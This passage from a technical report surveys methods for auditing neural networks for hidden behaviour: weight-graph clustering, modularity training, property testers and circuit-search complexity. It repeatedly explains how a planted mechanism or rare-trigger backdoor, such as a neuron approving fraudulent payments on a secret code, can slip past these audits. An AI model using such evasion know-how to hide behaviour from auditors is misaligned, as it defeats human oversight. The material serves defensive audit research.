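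A low share can arise by chance, because uneven weights make any graph easier to cut. The researchers also shuffled the weights within each layer, 50 times for most networks and 100 times for the largest, and clustered the shuffled networks. If the trained network scores lower than the shuffled versions, the arrangement of its weights must matter as well as their sizes.

The perceptrons had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or pictures of clothing. The largest networks were six published classifiers of ImageNet photographs. Some of the smaller networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, and some went through pruning, which removed 90% of their weights during extra training. These are some of the average shares:

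| Network | Trained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, digits | 84% | 85% |
| Same, pruned | 74% | 77% |
| Same, pruned, with dropout | 70% | 77% |
| Small convolutional network, digits, pruned | 87% | 84% |
| VGG, small photographs | 68% | 32% |
| Same, pruned, with dropout | 53% | 66% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 65% | 68% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 24.2% | 24.5% |

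All six ImageNet networks split into clusters more cleanly than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies, but ResNet-50's margin was half a percentage point. That margin is statistically clear only because the network's shuffled copies hardly differ from one another. In most of these networks, more than half of a typical cluster's edge weight leads outside it, so an auditor could not study the clusters in isolation. Inception-V3 does better, but Filan and colleagues attribute that to the parallel branches in its architecture.

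The VGG network trained without dropout or pruning was much harder to cut than shuffled versions of it. The shuffled versions' low score may not reflect useful modules, since a few neurons that are almost disconnected from the rest can also produce a low score. The researchers found near-zero scores of this kind in some trained perceptrons and retrained those networks until the scores rose.

The result also depends on the number of clusters. With only two clusters, none of 40 pruned perceptrons had a lower normalised cut than all of its shuffled copies. The perceptrons' normalised cuts were between 0.31 and 0.33. If all weights were equal, cutting these perceptrons between the first and second hidden layers would give 0.34, so the algorithm was probably separating early layers from late ones.

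Other experiments tested what causes the clustering. Perceptrons that memorised random labels for a small set of random images were more clusterable than their shuffles, but perceptrons that failed to learn a larger set were not. Clustering therefore seems to come from what a network learns, not from the training procedure alone. It also depends on the task. Perceptrons trained to add two digits shown side by side were 6 percentage points more clusterable than their shuffles, compared with 1 point when the two digits were always identical. A network can process two different digits separately before combining the results.

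Mixing two unrelated datasets, digits and pictures of vertical lines, had no such effect. The researchers expected the mixture to produce lower cuts than either dataset alone, but the scores fell in between. This is discouraging for an auditor because a harmful skill may be more like an extra dataset than like half of a sum.

### Whether clusters have distinct functions

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether clusters do different jobs. It split each cluster by layer and compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

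The lesion test measured how much accuracy fell when all weights into and out of a group were set to zero. Unusually many groups mattered more than their random counterparts. The typical group mattered more than a random group in VGG-16, but less in a smaller VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The lesions almost never hurt particular classes, such as dogs or trucks, more selectively than random lesions did.

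The second test used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step until it excites chosen neurons as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly excite a whole group, its neurons probably respond to related things. Images optimised this way usually excited clusters more strongly than random groups, so the neurons in a cluster seem to respond to shared visual features, even though the clusters don't correspond to classes.

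These results support using clusters to decide where to look first. Hod and colleagues describe their methods as a way to screen networks, and note that the tests don't identify what a group does. An auditor looking for a hidden behaviour could also miss it, because a lesion test on ordinary images can't reveal a group that matters only when a rare trigger is present.

### Rescaling can move the cheapest cut

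The payment network in the previous section showed that rescaling neurons can hide a cut. A chain of one input, one ReLU neuron and one output shows why. If the first weight is 1 and the second is 0.1, the output is 0.1 · ReLU(x). The minimum cut removes the second edge and groups the neuron with the input.

Multiplying the neuron's incoming weight by c = 0.1 and dividing its outgoing weight by c changes the weights to 0.1 and 1. The output is still 0.1 · ReLU(x), because ReLU(0.1x) = 0.1 · ReLU(x) for every x. But the minimum cut now severs the first edge, which groups the neuron with the output. The normalised cut also switches to the first edge, because its value is 1.05 for severing the weaker edge and 1.83 for severing the stronger one. The choice of c can therefore change which module the neuron is assigned to without changing the network's behaviour.

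In an appendix, Filan and colleagues point out that training a network to be clusterable would reward such rescaling without making the network "more modular in any real sense". When they train for clusterability, they therefore rescale every hidden neuron after each step so that its incoming weights and bias have a combined length of √2, and adjust its outgoing weights to compensate. They introduce this correction only for that kind of training. The shuffle test can't replace it, because shuffling mixes the weights of neurons with different scales and so changes the scales that need to be controlled.

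Both groups of researchers also account for batch normalisation, a step in many convolutional networks that rescales each channel to a standard spread, multiplies it by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. They include the rescaling and the learned factor in the edge strengths, so the arbitrary scale of the weights before the step no longer affects the result. The scale of the next layer's weights is still arbitrary, because dividing them by a positive number c and multiplying the learned factor and offset by c leaves the network's output unchanged.

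Hod and colleagues offer a more robust alternative, which connects neurons by how similarly their activations rank the same inputs. Multiplying a neuron's activation by a positive number doesn't change the ranks, so the graph stays the same. But the graph depends on the inputs chosen. If no test payment contains any part of the secret code, neuron B in the payment network always has the same activation, which can't correlate with any other neuron's. The graph can also be very large. Ten million neurons form 5 × 10^13 pairs, which would take up 50 terabytes at one byte each, although an auditor could reduce this by working layer by layer.

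Language models' weights can be rescaled in similar ways even when the models don't use ReLU. Many current models have gated perceptron blocks, which multiply two sets of sums together before applying the outgoing weights. Scaling one set by c and the outgoing weights by 1/c changes the graph but not the result.

### Modules that share neurons

Partitioning also assumes that each neuron belongs to one module, which isn't true under superposition. In the first section's example of three features stored in two neurons, suppose that one mechanism reads the feature in direction (−0.5, 0.87) and another reads the feature in direction (−0.5, −0.87). Each mechanism needs both neurons, so no assignment of neurons to modules can separate them. The weight graph can't distinguish their connections either, since it keeps only the absolute values of the weights, which are 0.5 and 0.87 for both mechanisms.

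Sometimes two functions share neurons but are still separable. If one neuron holds u + v and another holds u − v, switching off either damages both u and v, but half the sum of the two activations gives u exactly and half their difference gives v. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such separations by comparing three ways of dividing a network's activations between two functions: sorting the neurons into groups, rotating the activations before dividing them, and applying a more general invertible linear map instead of a rotation.

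In small recurrent networks trained on several cognitive tasks, the division could be tested by removing one part and checking that only one task suffered, then removing the other part and checking that only a different task suffered. For networks with the tanh activation function, the separation score was 0.00 for groups of neurons, 0.37 after rotation and 0.47 with the general map. Networks with softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, scored 0.59 for groups of neurons. Whether neurons make good units therefore depends partly on the network's activation function.

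The researchers tried to separate grammar from meaning in language models of 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They checked whether a sentence's nearest neighbours in the grammar part had the same structure, and whether its nearest neighbours in the meaning part were paraphrases. Their selectivity score is 0 if both parts retrieve the right sentences equally well and 1 if only the intended part does. In one model, the score for grammar rose from 0.33 with groups of neurons to 0.94 with the general map, and the score for meaning rose from 0.16 to 0.66.

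This is good evidence that information can be separable when neurons are not. It is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms in language models, because Saha and colleagues did not remove either part and test what the model could still do. The computation should scale well, since the map for a layer with 10,000 activations has only 10^8 entries. In an audit, though, someone must name the two functions in advance and supply examples of each, which limits the method because this is hard to do for an unknown behaviour.

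### Expert layers

Many large language models are already built in parts. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each large perceptron block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. An auditor doesn't have to search for this partition, but still has to find out whether each expert has a recognisable function.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) examined gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B, which have about 20 billion and 7 billion parameters. For every expert in a late layer, they took the 20 dictionary features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and they sorted all the features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert handled a single topic, its features would come from one group. The average expert's features came from 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 if features were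 assigned at random. The experts are somewhat specialised, then, but each covers many unrelated subjects. Superposition mixes unrelated features in individual neurons, and similar mixing seems to occur in these much larger components.

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) gives a reason to expect routing to be hard to interpret. A router is a linear map from activations to expert scores, so it must send tokens with similar activations to similar experts. Explaining the routing therefore requires explaining how the model arranges its activations. In the five models studied, routing often had no clear interpretation, and in some deep layers unrelated texts used almost the same experts while the model was reading the prompt.

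Standard expert models also perform badly when one keeps only the experts that seem relevant to a subject. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a standard model with 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active for each token. Keeping only a quarter of its experts lowered scores on tests in subjects such as physics and history by about 10 percentage points, and keeping only an eighth lowered them by 15.

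### Training for modularity

If modules don't appear by themselves, developers can train for them. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) describes an early method that gives each neuron a position in space, penalises long connections more than short ones, and swaps neurons during training to bring connected ones closer together. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error.

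Filan and colleagues had tried two other approaches. One penalised the small eigenvalues that determine how easily a graph can be cut. In small pruned perceptrons, it lowered the share of weight leaving a cluster from 59% to 46%, while accuracy fell from 93% to 90%. The other strengthened connections within chosen groups before training. In pruned perceptrons trained on digits, it lowered the share from 74% to 48% with no loss of accuracy, but it had little effect on convolutional networks.

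Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* that ordinary training leaves clusters entangled. They measured the share of squared weight that stays inside clusters. With two clusters, this share was 0.6 in a network trained on small photographs, compared with 0.5 for random weights. They report similar results for a language model with 70 million parameters. When they rewarded this share directly during training, a one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly with completely separate clusters.

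They also fine-tuned GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, to divide its perceptron blocks into four modules. About 1% of the predictions they tested relied on all four modules, compared with about 30% in a model fine-tuned without the reward. For image classifiers, the circuit for an average class had 61% more parameters in an ordinary network than in a modular one. But the reward uses raw squared weights, so rescaling a ReLU network's weights can change the reward without changing what the network computes. The lesion tests are therefore better evidence of separation than the reward.

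At a larger scale, the EMO method restricts all tokens in a training document to a shared pool of experts. Since a document tends to stay on one subject, groups of experts specialise in subjects such as health or US politics, without anyone labelling the data. The 14-billion-parameter model trained this way roughly matched the standard one overall. Keeping only a quarter of its experts lowered performance by about 1 percentage point, and keeping an eighth lowered it by about 3. *CORTEX (2026)* has a similar aim for models without experts, and learns which groups of parameters should serve which subjects.

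The EMO results show that a subset of experts is enough for a subject, which is useful for running a model with fewer resources. An audit would more often need to show that removing certain experts eliminates a harmful ability. The researchers suggest restricting risky knowledge this way but leave it to future work. Training for modularity also has to happen before the audit, so it depends on the developer's cooperation.

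### The case for internal interfaces

Some people who work on AI alignment argue that large models must contain modules, whatever the weight graph looks like. They reason that if two parts of a model do different kinds of work and need each other's results, they must exchange information in a consistent format for the receiving part to use it correctly. They expect these formats to spread and become stable, because a third part that joins later can learn the existing format more easily than the other two can learn a new one.

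On this view, auditors should look for the interfaces between modules first. Someone who understood an interface's format could read everything that passes through it and change a message with few side effects. Sceptics reply that optimisation favours whatever works, including shortcuts across module boundaries. They point to a central function in the MySQL database that has over 1,500 lines and refers to hundreds of variables, even though people wrote it and have maintained it for decades.

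The failure of graph cuts doesn't refute the argument. A busy interface may need strong connections, while a graph cut divides a network where connections are weak. A format could also occupy a subspace shared by many neurons, and the separation of grammar from meaning in language models is consistent with this. In transformers, the residual stream is an obvious shared channel.

Models don't have to divide into separable modules to perform well, at least at 14 billion parameters. The standard expert model and EMO performed about equally well, but only EMO could work with a small share of its experts. Routers also provide a direct test of how much auditors can learn from an interface, because auditors know exactly where routers are and what they compute. Lasy and colleagues used dictionary features to describe when each expert in gpt-oss-20b is active. These descriptions scored 0.49 for predicting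 an expert's activity, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on tokens, but they are still far from a full account.

The argument is also least useful for the behaviours that auditors most want to find. It depends on communication being frequent enough to make a shared format worthwhile. A planted mechanism that acts on one prompt in a million may need to send only a single signal, and that signal could use a format that auditors don't already understand.

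## What can be learned by reading only a small sample of the weights?

The clustering methods described so far read every weight in the network at least once. Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies what a randomised algorithm can learn from a small sample. Gishboliner and Shapira (2025), in *Polynomial Property Testing*, compare it to election polling. For example, an auditor can estimate the share of a model's weights that are negative to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence, from about 26,500 randomly chosen weights, whether the model has a million weights or a trillion.

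Whether a network splits into modules, or can ever produce a certain output, depends on how the weights combine, and a single weight outside the sample could change the answer. Property testers avoid this problem because they only distinguish networks that have a property from networks that are far from having it.

### What a tester promises

A graph is ε-far from a property if more than a fraction ε of its description would have to change for it to have the property. A property tester must, with probability at least 2/3, accept any graph that has the property and reject any graph that is ε-far from it. The tester may give either answer for a graph that lacks the property but is not ε-far from it.

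Running the test several times and taking the majority answer makes errors rarer, but it doesn't reduce ε. When a tester accepts, the auditor learns only that the graph is probably within ε of having the property. The usefulness of that result depends on what ε measures.

### Cutting dense graphs with a fixed number of queries

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron (1998), in *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation*, showed that some NP-hard questions about cuts become testable with a number of queries that doesn't depend on the size of the graph. Each query checks whether two given nodes share an edge. One of their testers tests whether a graph with n nodes has a bisection that cuts at most ρn² edges, for a chosen ρ.

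The testers pick a small random set of nodes and try every way of dividing it. Each division of the sample can be extended to the whole graph by assigning every other node to a side based on its edges to the sample. A second random sample is then used to estimate how many edges each of these divisions would cut. The number of divisions to compare depends only on ε, so the second sample can also be small. If the graph has the property, one can also use the tester's output to build an approximate partition of all the nodes in time proportional to n.

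Their general tester covers any partition into k parts with limits on the sizes of the parts and on the edges between them, but the number of queries it needs is exponential in k. According to Gishboliner and Shapira, Shapira and Stagni recently reduced this to a polynomial in k/ε. Related algorithms estimate how far a graph is from having a property instead of giving a yes-or-no answer, which would give an auditor more information. *On Efficient Distance Approximation for Graph Properties* (2020) gives such an algorithm for every partition property, again with polynomially many queries, and *Testing Implies Distance Estimation with Polynomial Loss* (2026) extends the idea to testable properties of dense graphs in general.

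The error term in all these results is εn² edges, regardless of how many edges the graph has. A model with ten million neurons and 10^12 weights has n² = 10^14, so ε = 0.01 allows every weight to be deleted. At that setting the tester can't distinguish the model from an empty graph, which is trivial to cut.

The dense model suits a single pair of layers better. Two fully connected layers of 10,000 neurons each have 10^8 weights and n² = 4 × 10^8, so ε = 0.01 permits four million changes, or 4% of the weights. If the auditor counts only weights above some threshold as edges, and all 10^8 pass, every bisection cuts at least 50 million edges. The tester can easily distinguish this pair from one that can be split by cutting a million edges. But a planted mechanism with 50 neurons in each layer has only 2,500 weights, and the tester could miss it unless ε were below about 6 × 10^-6.

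A fixed number of queries can still be impractically large, and the computation after the queries can take even more work. The running time of the bisection tester is at most exponential in about 1/ε³. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound is e^1000, or about 10^434, steps for ε = 0.1. Goldreich and colleagues note that a running time polynomial in 1/ε is unlikely, because it would give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP. An auditor could instead divide the sample with a heuristic such as spectral clustering, but would lose the tester's guarantee.

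### Finding clusters in sparse graphs

For sparse graphs, theorists measure changes relative to d·n, where d is the maximum degree and n is the number of nodes, so a tester may overlook up to ε·d·n edge changes. If every node has d edges, the graph has d·n/2 edges in total, and ε = 0.1 lets the tester overlook changes equal to a fifth of them.

Structure is harder to detect from a sample when a graph has fewer edges per node. Goldreich and Ron proved that even checking whether a sparse graph of n nodes is one well-connected cluster takes on the order of √n queries (recounted in *Testing Graph Clusterability*, 2018). In *Testing Cluster Structure of Graphs* (2015), Czumaj, Peng and Sohler gave a test for up to k clusters that uses close to this minimum number of queries.

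The square root comes from random walks. If two nodes are in the same cluster, long enough walks from each have similar distributions of endpoints. An algorithm can therefore test whether two nodes share a cluster by counting how often their walks end at the same place. With n possible endpoints, such matches only become common after about √n walks, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. For ten million neurons, √n is about 3,200.

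This tester has two error terms besides ε, and both are very loose. It must accept a graph if each cluster has an inner conductance of at least φ (no cut within the cluster has a conductance below φ) and the share of edges leaving each cluster is at most a constant times ε⁴φ². With φ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and a constant of 1, at most one edge in 40,000 may leave a cluster. In most of the trained image classifiers in the previous section, more than half of a typical cluster's edge weight leaves the cluster.

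The tester is only required to reject graphs that are ε-far from having clusters with inner conductance of about φ²ε⁴/log n. For the same values and ten million neurons, this threshold is about one in a million, so the tester may accept a graph whose supposed clusters are nearly disconnected internally. For two clusters, *Spectral methods for testing cluster structure of graphs* (2018) raises the threshold to a constant times φ²ε², or 0.0025 if the constant is 1.

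More practically, a clustering oracle can identify which cluster a given neuron belongs to without clustering the rest of the graph. Shen and Peng (2023), in *A Sublinear-Time Spectral Clustering Oracle with Improved Preprocessing Time*, made oracles work with less sharply separated clusters, though they misclassify slightly more nodes. Earlier oracles needed memory for about √n random-walk endpoints, where n is the number of neurons. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sublinear Spectral Clustering Oracle with Little Memory*, process the walks in small batches, so memory multiplied by query time is roughly n for very well-separated clusters. With ten million neurons and room for 100 endpoints, one query would take around 100,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

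The oracle may misclassify a share of each cluster proportional to the cube root of its outer conductance, the fraction of its edge weight that leaves the cluster. If one edge in a thousand leaves each cluster, the oracle may misclassify about 10% of the neurons. If half the edge weight leaves, as in real networks, the bound is 79% even with a constant of 1, and the theorem's assumptions no longer hold. Sampling can reduce the computation needed for clustering, but only on graphs with much better separated clusters than those found in trained networks so far.

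### Testing what a network computes

All these testers examine the graph and not the function that the network computes. Czumaj and Sohler (2025), in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, introduced a model for testing the function itself by reading weights. Their basic network has n inputs, each 0 or 1, one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons, and a single output. All weights lie between −1 and 1, and there are no biases. If A is the table of weights into the hidden layer and w the list of weights out of it, the network outputs 1 when

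w · ReLU(Ax) > 0

and 0 otherwise. The tester can ask for the value of any weight it chooses.

In this model, a network is (ε, δ)-close to computing a function if changing at most a fraction ε of the weights in each layer could produce a network that disagrees with the function on at most a fraction δ of all inputs. Otherwise, it is (ε, δ)-far.

Most of the paper concerns the constant-zero function, which outputs 0 on every input. If an output of 1 stands for a harmful action, a network that computes this function never takes the action. An auditor who compares a model with a simplified version of it also faces the question of whether a function is always zero, because two functions f and g are identical exactly when ReLU(f − g) + ReLU(g − f) is always zero.

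Deciding exactly whether a network computes constant zero is NP-hard, even with three hidden neurons. Czumaj and Sohler prove this with the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. Suppose the numbers have an even total W, since an odd total can't split evenly. Each number gets an input, which is 1 if the number belongs to the first group, and one extra input switches the network on. If the first group adds up to S, the final sum is

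1/W − |S/W − 1/2|.

For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, W is 6. Choosing {3} gives S = 3 and a final sum of 1/6, so the network outputs 1. Choosing {1, 3} gives S = 4 and a final sum of 0, so it outputs 0. The network outputs 1 on some input exactly when the list can be split into two groups with equal sums.

### How the constant-zero tester works

The tester picks s inputs and t hidden neurons at random. It reads only the weights between those inputs and neurons, and the weights from those neurons to the output. It scales up this sampled network's final sum to estimate the full network's, then subtracts a safety margin of εnm/16. It rejects the full network if any setting of the sampled inputs leaves a positive result, and accepts it otherwise.

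The proof first shows that a network far from constant zero must have an input with a final sum above εnm/8, where the largest possible sum is nm. Suppose no input had such a sum. One could then choose a share ε of the hidden neurons from those that push the output up, and set their incoming weights to 1 and their outgoing weights to −1. Each of these neurons would now lower the final sum by the number of input bits that are on. Almost every input has more than a quarter of its bits on, so the sum would fall by at least εnm/8 and the output would be 0 almost everywhere. This would mean the original network was close to constant zero, which is a contradiction.

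By the same kind of bound that pollsters use, the scaled-up estimate of the sum for that input is probably off by less than εnm/16. The sum is large enough that the estimate then stays above the margin, so the tester rejects.

When a network does compute constant zero, any of the 2^s settings of the sampled inputs that the tester tries could produce a false alarm. Each setting corresponds to an input of the full network with all the other bits at 0, and the true sum on that input is not positive. Only the sampling of hidden neurons can therefore cause a false alarm, and a large enough t makes it unlikely that any of the 2^s settings produces one.

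The total number of queries is of order ln²(1/(ελ))/ε⁶, where λ is the permitted chance of a wrong answer, and does not depend on n or m. The bound holds for any δ down to e^(−n/16), which is about 10^-271 for 10,000 inputs, so a network can count as far from constant zero even if it outputs a nonzero value only extremely rarely.

This result is compatible with NP-hardness because the bad behavior in the hard networks depends on tiny margins. In the partition network, the final sum on a triggering input is only 1/W, and the network becomes harmless if a single weight, the one that lets the third hidden neuron raise the output, is set to zero. A tester that tolerates small changes can ignore such cases.

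The numbers show how far this is from a practical method. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 1/3, the published sample sizes are

s = 2^20/ε² · ln(1/(ελ)) ≈ 3.6 × 10^8 inputs

t = 2^30/ε⁴ · ln(1/(ελ)) ≈ 3.7 × 10^13 hidden neurons.

The sample would contain 1.3 × 10^22 weights, about ten billion times as many as a model with 10^12 weights has. Czumaj and Sohler did not try to optimise the constants. Using only the inequalities that the proof needs reduces the sample to about 6 million inputs and 2 × 10^11 hidden neurons, which is still over 10^18 weights. The tester must then decide whether any of the 2^(6 million) settings of the sampled inputs gives a positive result. This is the original NP-hard question, on a network whose size does not depend on the model's.

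Czumaj and Sohler also give a tester that needs less computation and checks whether a network outputs 1 on every input in a specified set, a requirement that resembles one on a safety filter. It tries a few hundred random inputs instead of every setting, and estimates the final sum for each from sampled weights. For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and λ = 1/3, it uses 358 random inputs and about 5 × 10^11 weights, so the arithmetic would take one AI chip less than a second at its peak rate. But if the set contains less than 1% of all possible inputs, every network counts as close to meeting the requirement. An auditor concerned with rarer inputs would have to lower δ, and the number of random inputs grows in proportion to 1/δ.

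### Certainty, realistic inputs and depth

The constant-zero tester can wrongly accept or wrongly reject a network, so a rejection doesn't prove that the network ever outputs 1. An auditor who accuses a developer of shipping a harmful model would want a tester with one-sided error, which never rejects a network that computes constant zero.

Czumaj and Sohler show that such a tester needs on the order of m queries. If it has read at most m/4 weights, some choice of the remaining weights always makes the network compute constant zero, so the tester can never safely reject. Their one-sided tester samples inputs and reads the weights from each sampled input to every hidden neuron. For a network with a million inputs, a million hidden neurons and ε = 0.1, it reads about 2 × 10^11 of the 10^12 weights. Its rejections are more useful because each comes with an input on which the full network outputs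 1.

The basic model measures δ over uniformly random bits, which for a language model would correspond to random strings of tokens. Nearly all of these are gibberish, while an auditor cares about prompts that people might write. Czumaj and Sohler therefore also consider an unknown input distribution from which the tester can draw samples. They prove that testing for constant zero then takes at least on the order of n^(1−1/k) queries for every constant k, which is nearly linear in n, the number of inputs.

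The proof compares two kinds of network that look alike in small samples. One kind almost always computes constant zero. In the other, the inputs secretly form pairs, and both members of a pair have the same connections to the hidden neurons that push the output up. The unknown distribution always switches on both members together, and their combined effect makes the output 1. A tester can't tell the two kinds apart until it has looked at both members of some pair, which takes about √n queries for n inputs. Groups of k inputs raise this to about n^(1−1/k). For a million inputs, that is 1,000 queries for pairs and about 250,000 for groups of ten. Both are small compared with 10^12 weights, but the theorem gives only a minimum, without a method that achieves it.

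Depth is the most serious limit for modern models. For L hidden layers, each as wide as the input, the number of queries grows like ε^(−8L), and the theorem applies only if the width n satisfies

n ≥ 171 · (L + 1)² · (2/ε)^(2L) · (ln(2/δ) + L ln n).

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the part before the last bracket is 171 · 4 · 400 = 273,600 for one hidden layer. The bracket is 5.3 + ln n, so the width n appears on both sides. The smallest solution is n ≈ 273,600 · 20.9 ≈ 5.7 million. For two layers, the first part is 171 · 9 · 160,000 ≈ 246 million and the bracket is 5.3 + 2 ln n, which gives a width of about 1.3 × 10^10.

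| Hidden layers | Minimum width | ε^(−8L) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 million | 10^8 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^10 | 10^16 |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 10^24 |

The query counts in the last column omit constants and logarithms. The width requirement applies only to networks with two or more hidden layers, because the separate theorem for one hidden layer doesn't need it. A model with ten million neurons in 100 layers has 100,000 neurons per layer. At that width, no permitted value of ε satisfies the requirement, even for two hidden layers.

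### Every network is close to a trivial one

A further theorem of Czumaj and Sohler shows how much even a small ε can permit. It concerns constant zero and the OR function, which outputs 1 unless every input is 0. Every network with one hidden layer in their model is (ε, δ)-close to one of these two functions, provided that ε is at least 1/m and at least

2 · √(ln(2/δ)/n).

For 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.01, this is 2 · √(5.3/10,000) ≈ 0.046. Changing about 5% of the weights is therefore enough to make any such network give one fixed answer on at least 99% of inputs, whatever it computed before.

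On random inputs, the final sum usually stays near its average. Flipping one input bit changes the sum by at most m, and the effects of many independent bits largely cancel, so typical deviations are of order m√n. Rewiring a share ε of the hidden neurons moves the average by about εmn/2. With enough input bits, this shift is much larger than the deviations, so the sum has the same sign on almost every input.

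At a tolerance of 5%, some tests therefore become trivial. The OR function satisfies the safety-filter requirement for any set that leaves out the all-zero input, so every network with a positive average sum is close to meeting it. Czumaj and Sohler defend their definition by pointing to similar cases elsewhere in property testing, such as the dense graph model, where every large graph is close to both a connected graph and a disconnected one. They also stress that testing for constant zero remains meaningful, since some networks are close to the OR function but far from constant zero.

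Dangerous behaviour may depend on far less than 5% of the weights, which is a problem for an audit. The planted mechanism with 50 neurons in each of two layers uses 2,500 of the 10^8 weights between those layers, or 0.0025%. If the network would compute constant zero without the mechanism, the tester would need ε below 0.000025 to be sure of catching it, and 1/ε⁶ would exceed 4 × 10^27. The theorem also doesn't cover an ε this small, because it requires ε to be above 1/m, which is 0.0001 for 10,000 hidden neurons.

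Because of that last condition, the tester can miss a harmful output in a network of any size. If the output depends on a single hidden neuron, as fraudulent approvals in the payment network depend on neuron B, setting one outgoing weight to zero removes the output. That weight is only 1/m of the output layer, which is always within the tolerance, so the tester is not required to reject the network, no matter how many queries it makes.

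### What reading weights can catch

Reading weights can expose some networks that would almost certainly pass any feasible number of tests on random inputs. Czumaj and Sohler construct an example with n inputs and n hidden neurons. A small group of inputs raises the output through its own hidden neurons, while a group twice as large lowers it through others. The network outputs 1 only if more than twice as many inputs are on in the first group as in the second.

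Suppose there are a million input bits, with 20,000 in the first group and 40,000 in the second. A random input switches on about 10,000 bits in the first group and 20,000 in the second, so the output is almost always 0. By the paper's bound, the chance of an output of 1 is at most e^(−2500), or about 10^-1086, so an auditor who ran random inputs would in practice never see one. But the network is far from constant zero for ε = 4 × 10^-6, because many inputs would produce a large positive sum. For a fixed ε, the number of random inputs needed grows exponentially with n, while the number of weights the auditor needs to read stays the same.

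At this size, the tester's bound for such a small ε is far above the network's 10^12 weights, so the auditor would read them all and the advantage would not really come from sampling. The two groups would then be obvious, because each forms a separate block of weights equal to 1.

The behaviour in this example is also hard to find only if the auditor tests random inputs. An auditor who switched on each of the million inputs on its own would find it quickly, because any single input from the first group makes the output 1 when all the others are off. That search would miss a secret code that requires many particular bits at once, and if a single hidden neuron recognised the code, the tester could accept that network too.

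## How hard is it to find the smallest circuit behind a behaviour?

An auditor who has seen a model do something worrying may want to know which components produce that behaviour. The auditor no longer has to search for a rare trigger, but there are still exponentially many candidate circuits. Adolfi and colleagues worked out which questions about circuits a fast method could answer. They studied multilayer perceptrons, treated every neuron as a separate component, and required the circuit's output to equal the model's exactly.

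### Five questions about circuits

The table gives their results for five questions, each with a size limit k. A local version covers known inputs, and a global version covers every possible input.

| Question | What the auditor looks for | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | At most k neurons that reproduce the output on their own | NP-complete | Sigma-2-complete |
| Ablation | At most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
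| Patching | At most k neurons that bring about another input's output when they take their activations from that input | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Necessary circuit | At most k neurons whose removal breaks every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Robustness | Confirmation that removing any k neurons from a chosen set leaves the output unchanged | coNP-hard | coNP-hard |

coNP is the counterpart of NP in which "no" answers, rather than "yes" answers, have evidence that can be checked quickly. Robustness has this form because a single harmful removal disproves it.

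Each question has a different use in an audit. A small sufficient circuit is a short description of how the behaviour arises. Ablation finds neurons that can be switched off to disable the behaviour, and patching finds neurons that could steer it. Robustness measures redundancy, which matters when a developer claims to have removed a dangerous skill by deleting a few neurons. Other neurons may still be able to produce it.

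### How a circuit search can solve a graph problem

Adolfi and colleagues prove that the local search for a sufficient circuit is NP-hard by translating a known hard problem into it. That problem is to decide whether a graph contains a clique, a set of k nodes that all connect to one another.

Take a graph with nodes a, b, c and d and edges ab, ac, bc and cd, and ask whether it contains a clique of three nodes, that is, a triangle. The translation builds a network with ten neurons:

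- One input neuron has the value 1.
- Four node neurons, one for each node, copy the input.
- Four edge neurons, one for each edge, add up the neurons for the edge's two ends and subtract 1. An edge neuron is ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 if both of its node neurons are present, and ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 if one is missing.
- One output neuron adds up the edge neurons and subtracts 2. It gives 1 if the result is above zero, so it needs at least three active edges.

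The full network has four active edges and outputs 1. Suppose we want a sufficient circuit of at most eight neurons. It must include the input neuron, the output neuron and at least three edge neurons, which leaves at most three node neurons. Three edges fit among three nodes only if they form a triangle. Keeping a, b, c, ab, ac and bc works because 3 − 2 = 1. Any other three edges, such as ab, bc and cd, touch all four nodes and bring the total to nine neurons.

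If the graph were a square with edges ab, bc, cd and da, any three edges would touch all four nodes, so the smallest circuit would have nine neurons. Anyone who can answer the question about circuits can therefore tell whether the graph has a triangle.

The same construction works for any k. The output neuron subtracts k(k − 1)/2 − 1, and the size limit is 2 + k + k(k − 1)/2. The network is quick to build because it has only one neuron per node, one per edge and two others. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore give a fast method for finding cliques, and so for solving every problem in NP.

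Adding an edge bd to the first graph gives it two triangles, abc and bcd, so the network has two smallest circuits, each with eight neurons. Two auditors could report different circuits and both be right. The neuron for edge bc belongs to both circuits, but switching it off in the full network leaves four active edges, and the output stays at 1. Switching off the neuron for node b leaves only two active edges, and the output drops to 0. So switching off a neuron may not disable a behaviour, even if every smallest circuit contains that neuron.

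### Small circuits and shallow networks

The clique construction shows that the search remains hard even when the network is shallow and the circuit is small. The network has four layers, one input, one output and no weight above 1, however large the graph is. Its largest bias and the size of the circuit depend only on k.

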